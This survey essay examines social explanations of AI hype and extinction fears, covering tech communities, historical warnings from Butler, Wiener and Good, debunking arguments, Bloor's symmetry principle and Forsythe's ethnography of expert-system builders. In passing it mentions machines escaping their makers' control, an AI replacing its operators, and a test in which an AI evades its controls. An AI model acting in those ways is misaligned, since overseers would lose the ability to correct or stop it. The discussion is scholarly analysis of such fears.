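# Sociological and ethnographic explanations of AI hype and existential-risk beliefs in technology communities

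## The communities, their beliefs about AI and what there is to explain

Many of the people who build or fund artificial intelligence expect it to change the world within their working lives, and some fear it will end human life. Anthropologists, sociologists and scholars of religion have tried to explain these expectations by looking at whom these people work with, what they read, who pays them and what their friends admire. Part of this research is ethnography, in which researchers study a group by taking part in its life over time, observing and interviewing its members. The rest draws on documents, surveys and history. The research also covers doubters, since social reasons can lead a person to dismiss a danger as easily as to fear one.

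Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system about as capable as people across most mental work. Definitions vary, which matters when judging whether AGI is close. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers and told them to count a system as AGI only if it was better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, which is a much higher bar. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A future in which people survive permanently as wards of machines could therefore count as an existential catastrophe, even if nobody died.

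### Who the groups are

The laboratories are mostly companies, chiefly OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. Their executives speak for them in public, but their engineers hold a wide range of views. Investors finance the industry, and some of them, such as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, also write about how it should develop.

The rationalist community is the movement around the web forum LessWrong and related blogs. It promotes better reasoning, and its members have warned about AI for about two decades. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, and many of its members have concluded that preventing an AI catastrophe is among the best. These two movements supplied many of the people in what this report calls the AI safety community, the overlapping researchers, funders and forums whose main concern is catastrophic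 risk from advanced AI. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of 17 interviews with experts in the field, suggests that this community is less uniform than outsiders tend to assume. Many respondents held the standard view, that the main threat is an AI with the wrong goals taking over, but the interviewer met more opposition to it than expected. Seventeen interviews are enough to show that this disagreement exists, but too few to estimate how common each view is.

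Accelerationists want developers to build AI as fast as they can and reject most warnings of catastrophe. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, an essay sympathetic to them, traces the label "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, to a May 2022 tweet by a user called Beff Jezos, whom Forbes later identified as Guillaume Verdon. The name mocks effective altruism. Andreessen and Garry Tan, president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, adopted the label. Andreessen later published a manifesto that, according to a hostile account in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, treats people who would put guardrails on AI as no better than murderers because they delay technology that might save lives. The founders of e/acc have at times been milder, telling followers that they support work on aligning AI with human welfare and object to fear as the main guide.

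The AI ethics community studies harms that AI systems already cause, such as biased hiring software, unaccountable decisions about welfare payments, and the spread of disinformation. Roughly, a safety researcher attributes a failure to a badly specified objective, while an ethics researcher attributes it to a social system that has built old inequalities into software. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, draw a similar contrast and measure how separately the two camps work. They sorted 6,442 papers from major AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 by counting safety and ethics keywords, then mapped who wrote with whom. Some 83% of co-authorship links joined people in the same category, and 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the camps. The separation is real, but the 83% figure probably overstates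 it, since by the same keyword count about half of the authors with two or more papers had touched both subjects. The keywords also identify only a paper's topic, so they can't show whether its author expects extinction.

*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) cites a typology by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh of four forms that relations between the camps can take: radical confrontation, disengagement, coexistence in separate compartments, and critical bridging. Bridging is difficult partly because the two communities prioritize different problems and have different sources of funding, according to *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026). They also mean different things by "safety". Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, compared a 2022 White House blueprint, which recommends audits and protection from discrimination, with SB 1047, a California bill aimed at preventing mass casualties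 and huge financial losses. A model could meet either document's standard for safety without meeting the other's.

Sceptics doubt that current methods will lead to AGI, or that AGI would be dangerous if they did. The best known is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's systems. He has put the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI below 1%, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%. Field found that respondents fell loosely into two clusters, those who see AI as a tool that can be switched off and those who see it as an agent that might resist. The first cluster knew fewer AI safety terms, and Field infers that some scepticism comes from not having read the literature. That may be right, but the correlation is weak (−0.23 between knowing one central term and thinking the risks overstated), and people who find a worry silly at first have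 little reason to read about it.

Some of these groups have more in common than their quarrels suggest. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, written by a critic of both movements, places accelerationists and effective altruists in nearly the same position, far from AI ethics. On that account, the two differ mainly over how large the existential risk from AGI is. People who agree about the risk can still be opponents. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes protesters rallying against the AI race outside the San Francisco office of Anthropic, whose chief executive has publicly endorsed the warning of extinction.

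### Four beliefs that come apart

Talk of "AI hype" or "AI doomerism" conflates at least four beliefs that a person can hold separately: that AGI is near, that it will bring abundance, that it may cause human extinction, and that it deserves attention before other problems.

Accelerationists typically hold the first two beliefs and reject the third. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec accepted the third but still argued for developing intelligent machines quickly. He thought that they threaten our existence, but that a culture without them will eventually face a virus or an asteroid it cannot survive. A person can also believe that extinction is possible but AGI is far off.

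Ordinary researchers also mix these beliefs. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both. Similarly, 42% said AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, so at least about a fifth must have held that view while also agreeing that researchers should be concerned. The sample is poor. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and those with a keen interest may have been more likely to do so. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that also funded the survey. The answers also predate the AI systems of 2025 and 2026, so the percentages are a weak guide to current opinion. Even so, the survey supports the point that people can hold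 one of these beliefs and reject another, because that requires only some respondents who do.

The fourth belief differs in kind from the others because it compares AI with everything else that money and talent could go to. Facts alone do not settle it. Critics from AI ethics argue that attention to unlikely catastrophes draws resources away from present harms, which fall mostly on marginalised people. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument. Someone could accept every technical premise about extinction and still find the argument persuasive, or think extinction very improbable and still reject the argument because so much is at stake. Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, made a similar point to the critics' at the British AI safety summit of November 2023. Wang quotes her asking, of a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, "is that not existential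 for her?"

A social explanation therefore has to specify which belief it explains. A company raising money has an obvious reason to want the public to believe that AGI is near and will make everyone rich. It is harder to explain why the company would want the public to believe that its product may kill them, and the explanation for the first belief does not also explain the second.

### Warnings older than the companies

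The fear that machines will displace people is far older than DeepMind (founded in 2010), OpenAI (2015) and Anthropic (2021). A timeline of this fear in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) begins with the English writer Samuel Butler, who in 1863 foresaw machines holding "the real supremacy over the world" and urged his readers to destroy every one of them. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip us and that we should expect them to take control.

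The first full argument by a working scientist that people in the field still cite is *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). Norbert Wiener was the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He started from a program that learned to play checkers and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, which showed that a machine can get beyond its maker's control in at least a narrow sense. Machines also act faster than people can follow, so we may understand what one is doing only after it has finished, when criticism comes too late. Meanwhile, the machine pursues a goal that may not be the one its owner had in mind. Wiener imagined a bottle factory, programmed for maximum output, that bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles, and a war-fighting machine, trained on war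 games, that wins on points while sacrificing national survival. He concluded that if we cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, we had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire". His argument does not require AGI. Wiener expected the brain to stay ahead of the machine at some level for a long time, and he declined to guess when a computer would play master chess.

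The British mathematician I. J. Good (1966), in a paper that later writers usually date to 1965, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Organism.earth's collection of quotations from Good omits that proviso but includes his opening claim, that human survival depends on building the machine early, and his incorrect forecast that one would more probably than not exist before the end of the twentieth century. Good's paper presented the machine as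 near, enormously beneficial and dangerous at a time when nobody had an AGI company to promote, and by 1970 he was asking for an association to work out safeguards. He had also noticed that an off switch might not help, since a clever machine could recommend its own operators and then replace them with robots.

Some of these people read one another. Wiener cites Butler's prophecy, and the novelist Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) quotes Good. According to Muehlhauser, many of the later writers on AI risk tried out their ideas on the extropians mailing list, launched in 1991. His timeline calls for some caution, because he compiled it while running an institute devoted to the danger, and a movement that looks for precursors will find them. A list of precursors shows that an idea existed, but not how many people took it seriously, and it omits those who were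 indifferent to it.

That institute, the Singularity Institute, was founded in 2000 and is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, shifted its focus to the risks around 2005. In 2006 he and the economist Robin Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias, and LessWrong grew out of it in 2009. Under the heading "Indifference, Not Malice", the institute warned that an AI might have other uses for the scarce resources people need to live. It thought this likelier than a robot rebellion, which it dismissed as science fiction. The worry is recognisably Wiener's bottle factory on a larger scale, driven by Good's intelligence explosion.

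According to The New Atlantis, the technology industry for years treated such talk as an intellectual ornament. ChatGPT changed that in late 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than a thousand people initially signed it. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling mitigating the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. The organisers wrote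 in *Statement on AI Extinction* that they hoped to widen the range of what people could discuss in public.

It is easy to read too much into the sentence. It gives no date or probability, and the word "alongside" puts AI level with pandemics and nuclear war, not ahead of them. Someone could sign it while believing that AGI was fifty years away. The change since Good's day was in who was speaking. The fear of extinction did not start with the companies, though they may have spread it and may have profited from it.

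### Four questions about one belief

The question "Why do they believe it?" can mean why a belief arose, why it spread, why it persists, or what it does for the people who hold it. Writers on AI culture often answer one of these questions and let readers assume that the answer covers all four.

Joan, a hypothetical engineer, believes that AGI will arrive within five years. She came to this belief alone, as a student, after a program solved a problem set that had taken her a weekend and after she spent an evening on Good's argument. That explains how the belief arose in her, while how it first arose in the world is a question for historians. She then joins a laboratory where nearly everyone shares it. The belief may have become common there without persuasion, because the laboratory hired people who already held it and doubters took jobs elsewhere. Three years later, a date she had privately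 set passes. Her belief persists, and she moves the date back, partly because her colleagues have moved theirs and partly because the models did improve, though not as she had predicted. The belief is also useful to her throughout this time. It helps her make sense of seventy-hour weeks, gives her something in common with her flatmates, and makes her shares in the company seem likely to be worth a fortune.

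The answers differ, and so does the evidence that would test them. What she read at nineteen may help explain why she first came to hold the belief, but hardly why she still does. Hiring records and the views of applicants who turned the job down would help show why the belief is common in her building. She held it before she had the shares, the flatmates or the job, so those benefits don't explain why she adopted it, though they might explain why she has never looked hard for reasons to drop it.

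The same questions apply to her old professor, who tells each new class that AGI is a century away. He too picked up his view somewhere, works among people who share it, and would find it awkward to give up. Whether this counts against what he or Joan believes depends on whether the causes of a belief have anything to do with its truth.

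## When explaining a belief counts against it

Most people believe that the earth goes round the sun because a teacher told them so. That is a social cause, and the belief is true. Finding a social cause for somebody's belief about AI is therefore not enough to discredit it. For that, a critic needs a debunking argument:

1. X causes people to hold the belief.
2. X would have caused them to hold it whether or not it was true.
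3. So the fact that they hold it is no evidence that it is true.

In *Debunking arguments*, Korman (2019) gives the example of a book about events on a distant planet. You believe the book, then learn that its author wrote it as fiction and had no information about any distant planet. Events on the planet don't help explain your belief, so you should give it up. The book could still be accurate by luck, and Korman stresses that a debunking argument cannot by itself show that a belief is false.

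### Causes that are also reasons

Critics seldom have trouble finding an X. It is much harder to show that X would have produced the belief anyway.

Joan, the hypothetical engineer, came to expect AGI after an evening reading Good's argument about machines that design better machines. "You only believe that because you read Good" is true of her, but it is hardly a criticism, since reading an argument is a proper way to form beliefs. The writer C. S. Lewis distinguished ordinary causes from "a special kind of cause called 'a reason'", in a passage that a reader quotes beneath the blog post *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017). *You just believe that because* (White 2010) gives the example of a belief that Tom's baby is a boy. A memory largely sustains the belief, so the memory belongs in a causal explanation, but it is also the believer's grounds. The remark about Good would count against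 Joan only if a bad argument would have persuaded her just as easily. Perhaps it would have, since she was a student reading late at night. To find out, one would ask which other startling arguments she met at that age and whether she rejected any.

Korman describes a common way to defend the claim that a given cause would have been enough to produce a belief. The debunker explains the belief completely without mentioning the facts it is about, so those facts are not needed to explain it. For a laboratory whose staff expect AGI soon, such an explanation would cover their shares, the hiring policy and the talk at lunch, but not what the models can do. Few studies of any group explain a belief that completely. They typically show that a social cause contributed, which does not rule out that the facts contributed too.

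Even a complete explanation of this kind can fail to debunk a belief, because the cause of the belief may depend on the facts. Korman calls this kind of reply a third-factor strategy. Feeding children helps them survive, which may explain both why evolution led us to think it good and why it is good. Similarly, suppose fast technical progress draws investors to AI, and their money alone makes engineers expect AGI soon. The same progress would also bring AGI nearer. The engineers would have a poor reason for their belief, but an outsider could still learn something from that belief, because without the progress the money would have gone elsewhere.

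A believer can also concede that her belief had a bad origin and keep it on better evidence. Korman's example is a teacher who learns from the roster that all thirty of next term's students are named Sam. That would be a huge coincidence, but the roster is good evidence that it happened. This reply becomes circular when the new evidence comes from the suspect source. Joan can't defend a belief that came from her colleagues' enthusiasm by asking them whether they are still enthusiastic, but she could point to test results from people with no stake in the answer.

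### The genetic fallacy and Bulverism

Suppose a critic argues that engineers expect AGI soon because they own shares in AI companies, and that AGI must therefore be far away. This is the genetic fallacy, inferring that a belief is false from its origin. The engineers' shareholdings are a reason to set their expectation aside and look for other evidence, but they do not support the critic's own forecast that AGI is far away.

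Bulverism is Lewis's name for a different mistake, in which a person assumes that an opponent is wrong and explains how he came to be wrong without first showing that he is. Lewis introduced the term in a 1941 essay and named it after an imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver. In the essay, five-year-old Bulver hears his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies that his father says so only because he is a man, and Bulver concludes that he never needs to refute anyone. According to FEE, a free-market foundation, Lewis took his real examples from Freudians, who attributed admiration for Elizabeth I to a mother complex, and from Marxists, who attributed support for economic freedom to the supporters' class.

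Writers on AI can easily explain why people hold a belief without addressing whether it is true. An essayist who assumes that no sensible person fears extinction, and traces the fear to the science fiction engineers read as boys, has left out any argument about the risk itself, the only thing that could show the fear to be mistaken. Someone who fears extinction and attributes a colleague's doubts to vanity, without answering them, makes the same mistake.

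Lewis wanted people to show that a belief is wrong before they explain why someone holds it. If he thinks he has a large bank balance, he wrote, you can find out whether he is right only by working through the sum yourself, not by studying his psychology. If his arithmetic is wrong, you may then ask whether wishful thinking caused the error.

That rule is sound for a bank balance, which anyone with the figures can add up, but it is too strict for questions that nobody can yet settle by calculation, such as when AGI will arrive. If Lewis kept his accounts secret and only announced that he was rich, it would matter if he announced this every month, in good months and bad. His announcement would then be no evidence of his wealth, and we could conclude this without assuming that he was poor. A debunking argument therefore doesn't require first refuting the belief, as long as its conclusion is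 only about how far to trust someone's word.

### What a social cause does to the odds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how far a debunking argument can move an estimate. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the claim is false)

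Suppose you give a 10% probability, or odds of 1 to 9, to the claim that AI poses a real risk of extinction, before you have heard what any expert thinks. Suppose also that experts would worry with probability 0.8 if the risk were real and 0.4 if it were not. (These figures are invented.) You then learn that the experts are worried. Since 0.8 is twice 0.4, your odds double to 2 to 9, a probability of 2/11, or about 18%.

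Now a sociologist persuades you that the experts' friendships and funding would make them worry with probability 0.8 even if there were no risk. The ratio is now 0.8 to 0.8, or 1, so your estimate goes back to 10%. It does not fall to zero, because the 10% never depended on the experts' worry. To lower it below 10%, the sociologist would have to show that experts are *more* likely to worry when there is no danger than when there is. A person who commits the genetic fallacy has to assume something like this, though it would be an odd thing to believe about experts.

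Most social causes probably explain only part of a belief. If friendships and funding raised the probability that the experts would worry about harmless AI from 0.4 to only 0.6, their worry would still bring the estimate to about 13%. How much a social explanation counts against the belief thus depends on how often these same people would worry if AI were harmless, which nobody can observe. Researchers can at best look for substitute evidence, such as how the group reacted to earlier dangers that turned out to be small.

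The number of worried experts matters less than it may seem. If three experts each reached their view independently, their agreement would double the odds three times, from 1:9 to 8:9, or a probability of 47%. If two of them merely copied the third, the odds should double only once, and the estimate should stay near 18%.

None of this affects the arguments and experiments behind the claim. The checkers program beat its programmer, whatever Wiener's reasons for worrying about it. If an AI system evades its operators' controls in a test that others can repeat, the motives of the person who first ran the test don't matter. Someone who has examined such evidence closely has little reason to change her mind when a sociologist discounts the opinion of the crowd. She should already have been giving that opinion less weight, because the crowd formed it partly from the same evidence, and she would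 otherwise count that evidence twice.

Collins (2014), in *Symmetry, Forced Asymmetry, Direct Apprehension and Elective Modernism*, points out that even a brilliant scientist has witnessed the proof of almost nothing outside a narrow specialism and knows the rest from hearsay. Members of the public rely almost entirely on hearsay about AI. A debunking argument that would hardly trouble a specialist can therefore remove most of a lay reader's grounds for belief.

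### Bloor's symmetry principle

Lewis complained that people explain only their opponents' beliefs. The sociologist David Bloor made a research rule against this. His 1976 book *Knowledge and Social Imagery* set out what he called the strong programme, and *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"* lists its four requirements. Sociologists should look for the causes of beliefs, explain both true and false beliefs, use the same types of cause for both (the symmetry principle), and accept that these requirements apply to sociology too.

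Bloor's symmetry principle is weaker than it sounds. Shahryari notes in *A Tension in the Strong Program* (2021) that Bloor required only the same *kinds* of cause, so one chemist's training may explain why she accepted a theory while another's rivalries explain why he rejected it. Bloor also allowed that non-social causes help to produce beliefs.

Bloor was arguing against a habit among historians and philosophers of science, who explained the acceptance of a good theory by the evidence for it and turned to religion, politics or money only when scientists had gone wrong. The philosopher Imre Lakatos formalized this division, with an "internal" history for the rational parts of science and an "external" one for the rest. Bloor objected that if researchers judge a belief before deciding what kind of cause to look for, the causes they report will reflect that judgement. This is a practical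 danger in research on AI, where someone who finds talk of extinction absurd will look for religion and money among the worriers, will probably find some of each, and may never look among the doubters, whose views seem too sensible to need explaining.

Collins defends symmetry with an example from Ireland. Many people in the North believe that the bread and wine of the mass only represent the body and blood of Christ, while many in the South believe that they become the body and blood. A sociologist explains both views by upbringing. One of the views may still be correct, but this explanation doesn't show which. Collins calls his approach methodological relativism, meaning that an analyst studying a dispute acts as though the natural world had no effect on what people come to believe about it.

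Debunking a belief requires showing that the facts made no difference to it. A researcher who follows Collins agrees to leave the facts out before she starts, so their absence from her account is not evidence that they made no difference. Even if she proves that a laboratory's lunches shape its forecasts, her study cannot show that the forecasts would have been the same if the models had stopped improving.

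The philosopher Larry Laudan objected in 1984 that Bloor had misdescribed his opponents. He wrote that philosophers had never supposed that rational beliefs have no causes. Many had denied only that the causes are social, and beliefs can have other kinds of causes. The physicists Alan Sokal and Jean Bricmont complained in 1997 that questions are decided mainly by nature in the sciences and by logic in mathematics, and that the strong programme neglects both.

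Collins's own research lends some support to their complaint. He had spent more than forty years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in space, and he reported in 2014 that believers and doubters argued in the same way with the same techniques. In September 2015 the LIGO detectors registered a wave. Most physicists took the result on trust, as Collins would expect, but the signal was still the most important event in how they came to agree, and a history of that agreement would have to include it.

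Shahryari finds a difficulty within Bloor's programme. Bloor also argued that reasons are social, because training and convention determine what a community counts as evidence. If this is right, a historian who explains true theories by reasons and false ones by politics is using social causes for both, and Bloor has no grounds to object.

Researchers who study beliefs about AI need to look equally hard for the causes of each side's beliefs, including good arguments and test results. They can do this without deciding whether reasons are ultimately social. Laudan could accept this approach, and I suspect most sociologists could too.

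### Explaining the sceptics

People who doubt that AI is an existential risk can also have personal and professional reasons for their view. A professor who has spent thirty years on machine learning, the family of methods behind today's AI, would find it unpleasant to conclude that her life's work might help to kill people. A younger colleague may keep quiet about extinction because he doesn't want a hiring committee to take him for a crank. Researchers who remember the field's embarrassing forecasts, such as Good's that an ultraintelligent machine would probably exist before 2000, have learned that they lose more respect by predicting too much than by predicting too little. Companies that sell AI can have a financial reason to dismiss the risk, since they may lose customers or face regulation if the public decides that their products are dangerous.

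*Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML*, an essay posted on LessWrong and the EA Forum, starts from a 2022 survey in which about half of the machine-learning researchers who replied put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more. The essayist proposed four habits of mind as a partial explanation of why people who gave such answers did so little about AGI.

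One explanation is that researchers prefer predictions that sound conservative, whereas a conservative engineer plans for the worst. In an example the essay takes from Yudkowsky, a cautious forecast of a toll bridge's revenue assumes half the expected traffic, while a cautious design for the bridge assumes ten times the expected traffic. Researchers also wait for an unmistakable alarm, and each looks calm while waiting for someone else to react. They treat AGI as similar to existing AI, as though we could infer much about a machine that can do science from the harmlessness of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. And they think of extinction as something remote, like a myth, so someone who would be horrified by a child's cancer can discuss the end of humanity calmly.

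Only some of these habits count against the beliefs they explain. If researchers are quiet because they are waiting for others to react, their silence isn't evidence that AGI is safe, because they would be quiet whether or not it was dangerous. But the comparison with AlphaGo is an argument, even if a weak one, and answering it means showing how AGI would differ from AlphaGo.

The essayist thinks disaster very likely and supports the claims about these habits with personal observation, not interviews. That invites a suspicion of Bulverism, but the central complaint doesn't depend on the danger being real. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 10% and does nothing has something to explain even if the true figure is zero. A commenter on the EA Forum made a stronger objection, arguing that many researchers will give a number in a survey without having a settled belief that corresponds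 to it, because they distrust abstract arguments unsupported by data. If so, their inaction follows from their standard of evidence rather than from ignoring their own estimates, and a critic would have to dispute that standard directly.

The same arithmetic applies to doubt. On the invented figures above, experts would be unworried with probability 0.2 if the risk were real and 0.6 if it were not. Learning that they were unworried would cut your estimate from 10% to about 3.6%. If career pressures would keep them unworried with probability 0.6 in either case, your estimate should return to 10%, and no higher. Unfamiliarity with safety concepts, which Field linked to lack of concern, has a similar effect, since people who have never encountered an argument will not be persuaded by it, whether it is good or bad.

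### A drug company and a volcano

The managers of a drug company believe that their new drug works. They have spent years on it, their bonuses depend on it, and anyone who thought it useless has probably left the team. They would very likely believe in the drug even if it did nothing, so their confidence should hardly affect a doctor's opinion of it. But none of this shows that the drug fails, since companies also sell the many drugs that do work.

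The doctor should look at the trials instead. If independent researchers ran them and published all the results, the managers' motives no longer matter. But if the managers' own company ran them, their motives are still relevant, because the company may have chosen a weak treatment for comparison or withheld disappointing trials. Arguments and experiments are safe from debunking only to the extent that outsiders can check them and see the ones that came out badly. The same applies to an AI laboratory's published tests of its own models, whether they make the models look safe or alarming.

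Volcanologists who live near a volcano also have social reasons for what they believe. They chose the profession because eruptions fascinated them, they talk about eruptions all day, and their grants depend on the danger. A sociologist could write a persuasive account of their worry without mentioning the volcano's activity. But if the volcano were extinct, they would not have moved there, and there would be no observatory, grants or conversations about it. Their worry also rises and falls with the tremors and gases they measure, which it would not do if it came from fascination alone. And since their own houses are in the path of the lava, they have a motive to think the volcano is safe, so their warnings deserve more weight than their fascination with eruptions would suggest.

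The hotel owner down the road has guests booked until August and says the mountain has always smoked. He might be right, but he would say the same before an eruption, so his calm is about as informative as the drug company's confidence.

Many AI researchers have money at stake, like the managers, and many work closely with the systems they talk about, like the volcanologists. But they have no record of past cases. Volcanologists can compare this month's tremors with those that came before earlier eruptions, whereas nobody has seen an AGI, safe or dangerous. That makes it hard to tell whether the worriers or the sceptics would think differently if they were wrong. The closest available test is to check what each of them said in advance would change their mind, and whether it did when it happened.

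## What fieldwork among AI researchers shows and where it stops

Observing people as the evidence changes helps show whether they change their minds, because people who explain themselves afterwards tend to make their reasons sound neater than they were. Since the late 1970s, a small number of ethnographers have watched AI builders argue, joke and abandon ideas. They mostly asked what the builders took intelligence, knowledge or life to be. Although few set out to explain forecasts of AGI, their findings bear on how hard the builders thought their task was.

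Sherry Turkle, a sociologist and psychologist at MIT, worked among the university's hackers and AI researchers, as well as children with computer toys, for her book *The Second Self* (1984). She found that people used computers to think about themselves. The AI researchers went furthest, describing the mind as a kind of program and hoping that their theories would take over much of psychology and philosophy. For anyone who thinks this way, building a mind is a large but finite programming job. It is hard to tell whether MIT taught its students to see minds as programs or attracted people who already did.

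In the 1990s, the anthropologist Stefan Helmreich did fieldwork among artificial life researchers, mainly at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico. They wrote programs in which pieces of code copy themselves, mutate and compete. Some said they had made new living things, not just models of them. In *Silicon Second Nature* (1998), Helmreich connected this belief with the stories the researchers drew on, including biblical creation, Darwinian evolution and science fiction. But many biologists grew up with the same Bible and novels and don't consider such programs alive. To show that the stories made the difference, he would have had to study some of those biologists too.

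### Diana Forsythe and the knowledge cliff

Diana Forsythe, also an anthropologist, came closer to explaining why builders might expect too much. From the late 1980s she spent years in laboratories that built expert systems, programs that encode a specialist's rules. Mycin, a well-known example, advised on medical diagnosis and prescription. To build such a program, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed an expert face to face and turned the answers into rules. The engineer was usually a graduate student, according to Roy's *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, a student paper from an MIT course.

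In *The construction of work in artificial intelligence* (1993), Forsythe argues that the AI engineers she studied used the word "work" selectively when they talked about their own jobs. They counted writing code, but mostly not the meetings, phone calls and favours that kept a laboratory going. They viewed the experts they interviewed just as selectively. They relied on interviews, which capture only what a person can put into words, and often took a single expert to represent her whole field. They also assumed that everything useful was in the expert's head. As Roy notes, a social scientist would have watched the expert at work and compared what she did with what she said she did.

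In a hypothetical case, an engineer building a program to recommend drugs interviews a hospital doctor about infections. She gives him rules that connect symptoms, test results and drugs. She also rings the ward before trusting a temperature on the chart, because the night staff sometimes copy down the previous one, but she doesn't mention this. Neither of them thinks of the call as part of her expertise. The program does well on test cases, which have correct charts, but on the ward it gets a wrong chart and recommends the wrong drug, with no sign of a problem.

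According to Forsythe, the builders said that such a system could "fall off the knowledge cliff", because it performed well inside its rules and failed abruptly outside them. They regarded the cliff as a purely technical problem, so the engineer in the example would add a rule about suspicious temperatures and carry on. Forsythe argued that the cliff also came from the builders' unspoken assumptions about what work is. If she was right, the new rule would fix one failure, but the engineer would be just as surprised by the next phone call that nobody told him about.

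Some builders understood the weakness well. Seven years before Forsythe's article, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, wrote that programs like Mycin mostly use ready-made tactics instead of reasoning from first principles, and often don't specify the limits of their knowledge. These computer scientists had no wish to embarrass the field, so their account is good support for Forsythe's description of the failure. It also means her claim has to be that the builders noticed the weakness but explained it incompletely.

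### From a small-looking task to an early date

Forsythe was explaining why the programs failed, not why people made bold forecasts, but her explanation is easy to extend to the forecasts. A team might think a doctor's expertise amounts to about 400 rules, encode 300 of them in a year, and expect to finish in another four months. If capturing the doctor's phone calls, her habits and what her colleagues know would take 1,600 rules beyond those 400, the team has done only 15% of the job and needs more than five and a half years at the same pace. Failures may not correct the estimate, because each one looks like a single missing rule, and so the team always seems to have nearly finished.

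This could support a debunking argument about the belief that AGI is near, since people who overlook most of a task will think it is nearly done whether or not it is. Overlooking the work gives them no special reason to fear AGI, but if they already think AGI is dangerous, they will think the danger is close. A direct test is missing, because Forsythe did not compare the forecasts of engineers who noticed tacit work with those of engineers who overlooked it.

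A less charitable explanation of the same optimism is that it was partly advocacy. *Conceptions of the Social that Stand Behind Artificial Intelligence Decision Making* describes decades of promises that brought in government funding and media attention and then went unfulfilled, and blames proponents who carefully constructed the stories that justified the field. Forsythe's mechanism would instead make the optimism an honest mistake. Missed forecasts are compatible with both explanations. An ethnographer who spent every day with the researchers might be able to choose between them by comparing how hopeful the researchers were in casual conversation and in their grant applications.

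### Was she fair to the engineers?

In *Knowing Engineers?*, James Fleck disputed Forsythe's portrait of the engineers. She replied in *STS (Re)constructs Anthropology*. STS is science and technology studies, the field in which both were publishing, and as the title suggests, her reply was partly about what that field had turned anthropology into. The exchange shows her to be an unabashedly critical scholar, according to AcaWiki's summary of her collected essays, *Studying Those Who Study Us*.

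Forsythe's account calls for some caution because anthropologists tend to think that knowledge is local, shared and hard to define. An anthropologist who brings that view to a laboratory will find that engineers have a thinner theory of knowledge, and could mistake a difference between two professions for a defect in one of them. This objection only partly applies to Forsythe, because the builders had reported the cliff themselves. Roy adds that users resisted many expert systems that performed very well technically. But Forsythe's explanation of the cliff relies on her theory of knowledge, and an engineer could accept all her observations and still argue that better software would fix the problem.

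Roy's more specific complaint is that Forsythe studied too narrow a group. Elsewhere in AI, Davis and colleagues were writing in 1993 that any representation of knowledge is a stand-in for the real thing and unavoidably leaves something out. Roy suspects that the engineers equated knowledge with rules because their software accepted only rules. This rival explanation of what Forsythe saw implies that later AI builders, using other software, might have a broader idea of knowledge.

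### When nobody writes the rules

Developers don't need to interview the doctor to build a system that learns from data, because the program adjusts itself to fit many thousands of past cases. If the doctor's calls to the ward left traces in the records, such as a corrected temperature or a delayed prescription, the program may learn the pattern even though nobody described it. Large language models have acquired much of the everyday knowledge and ordinary language that expert systems lacked. Anyone who concluded from Forsythe's work that computers would never handle tacit knowledge was too pessimistic. Roy agreed with much of Forsythe's criticism but was less pessimistic. He expected that a true automated expert would need to learn much as a person does, from life as well as from training.

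Human work can still be deleted at other points. *Artificial intelligence* (Cearns 2026), an encyclopedia survey of the anthropology of AI, gives the example of Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people click, sort and label the material that AI systems depend on. Its name comes from an eighteenth-century chess machine with a human player hidden inside. Anyone who credits a program with its labellers' work will overrate what it could do without them.

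For *Pixels and Weights*, his doctoral thesis at Lund University, the sociologist Isak Engdahl (2025) observed and interviewed researchers in several laboratories that work on computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images. The researchers spent much of their day joining components into one working model, a task he calls "pipeline welding". They couldn't fully see why the model behaved as it did, and they made sense of it by talking it over with one another. To use a model trained elsewhere, they had to rebuild parts of it, which required their colleagues' expertise and goodwill.

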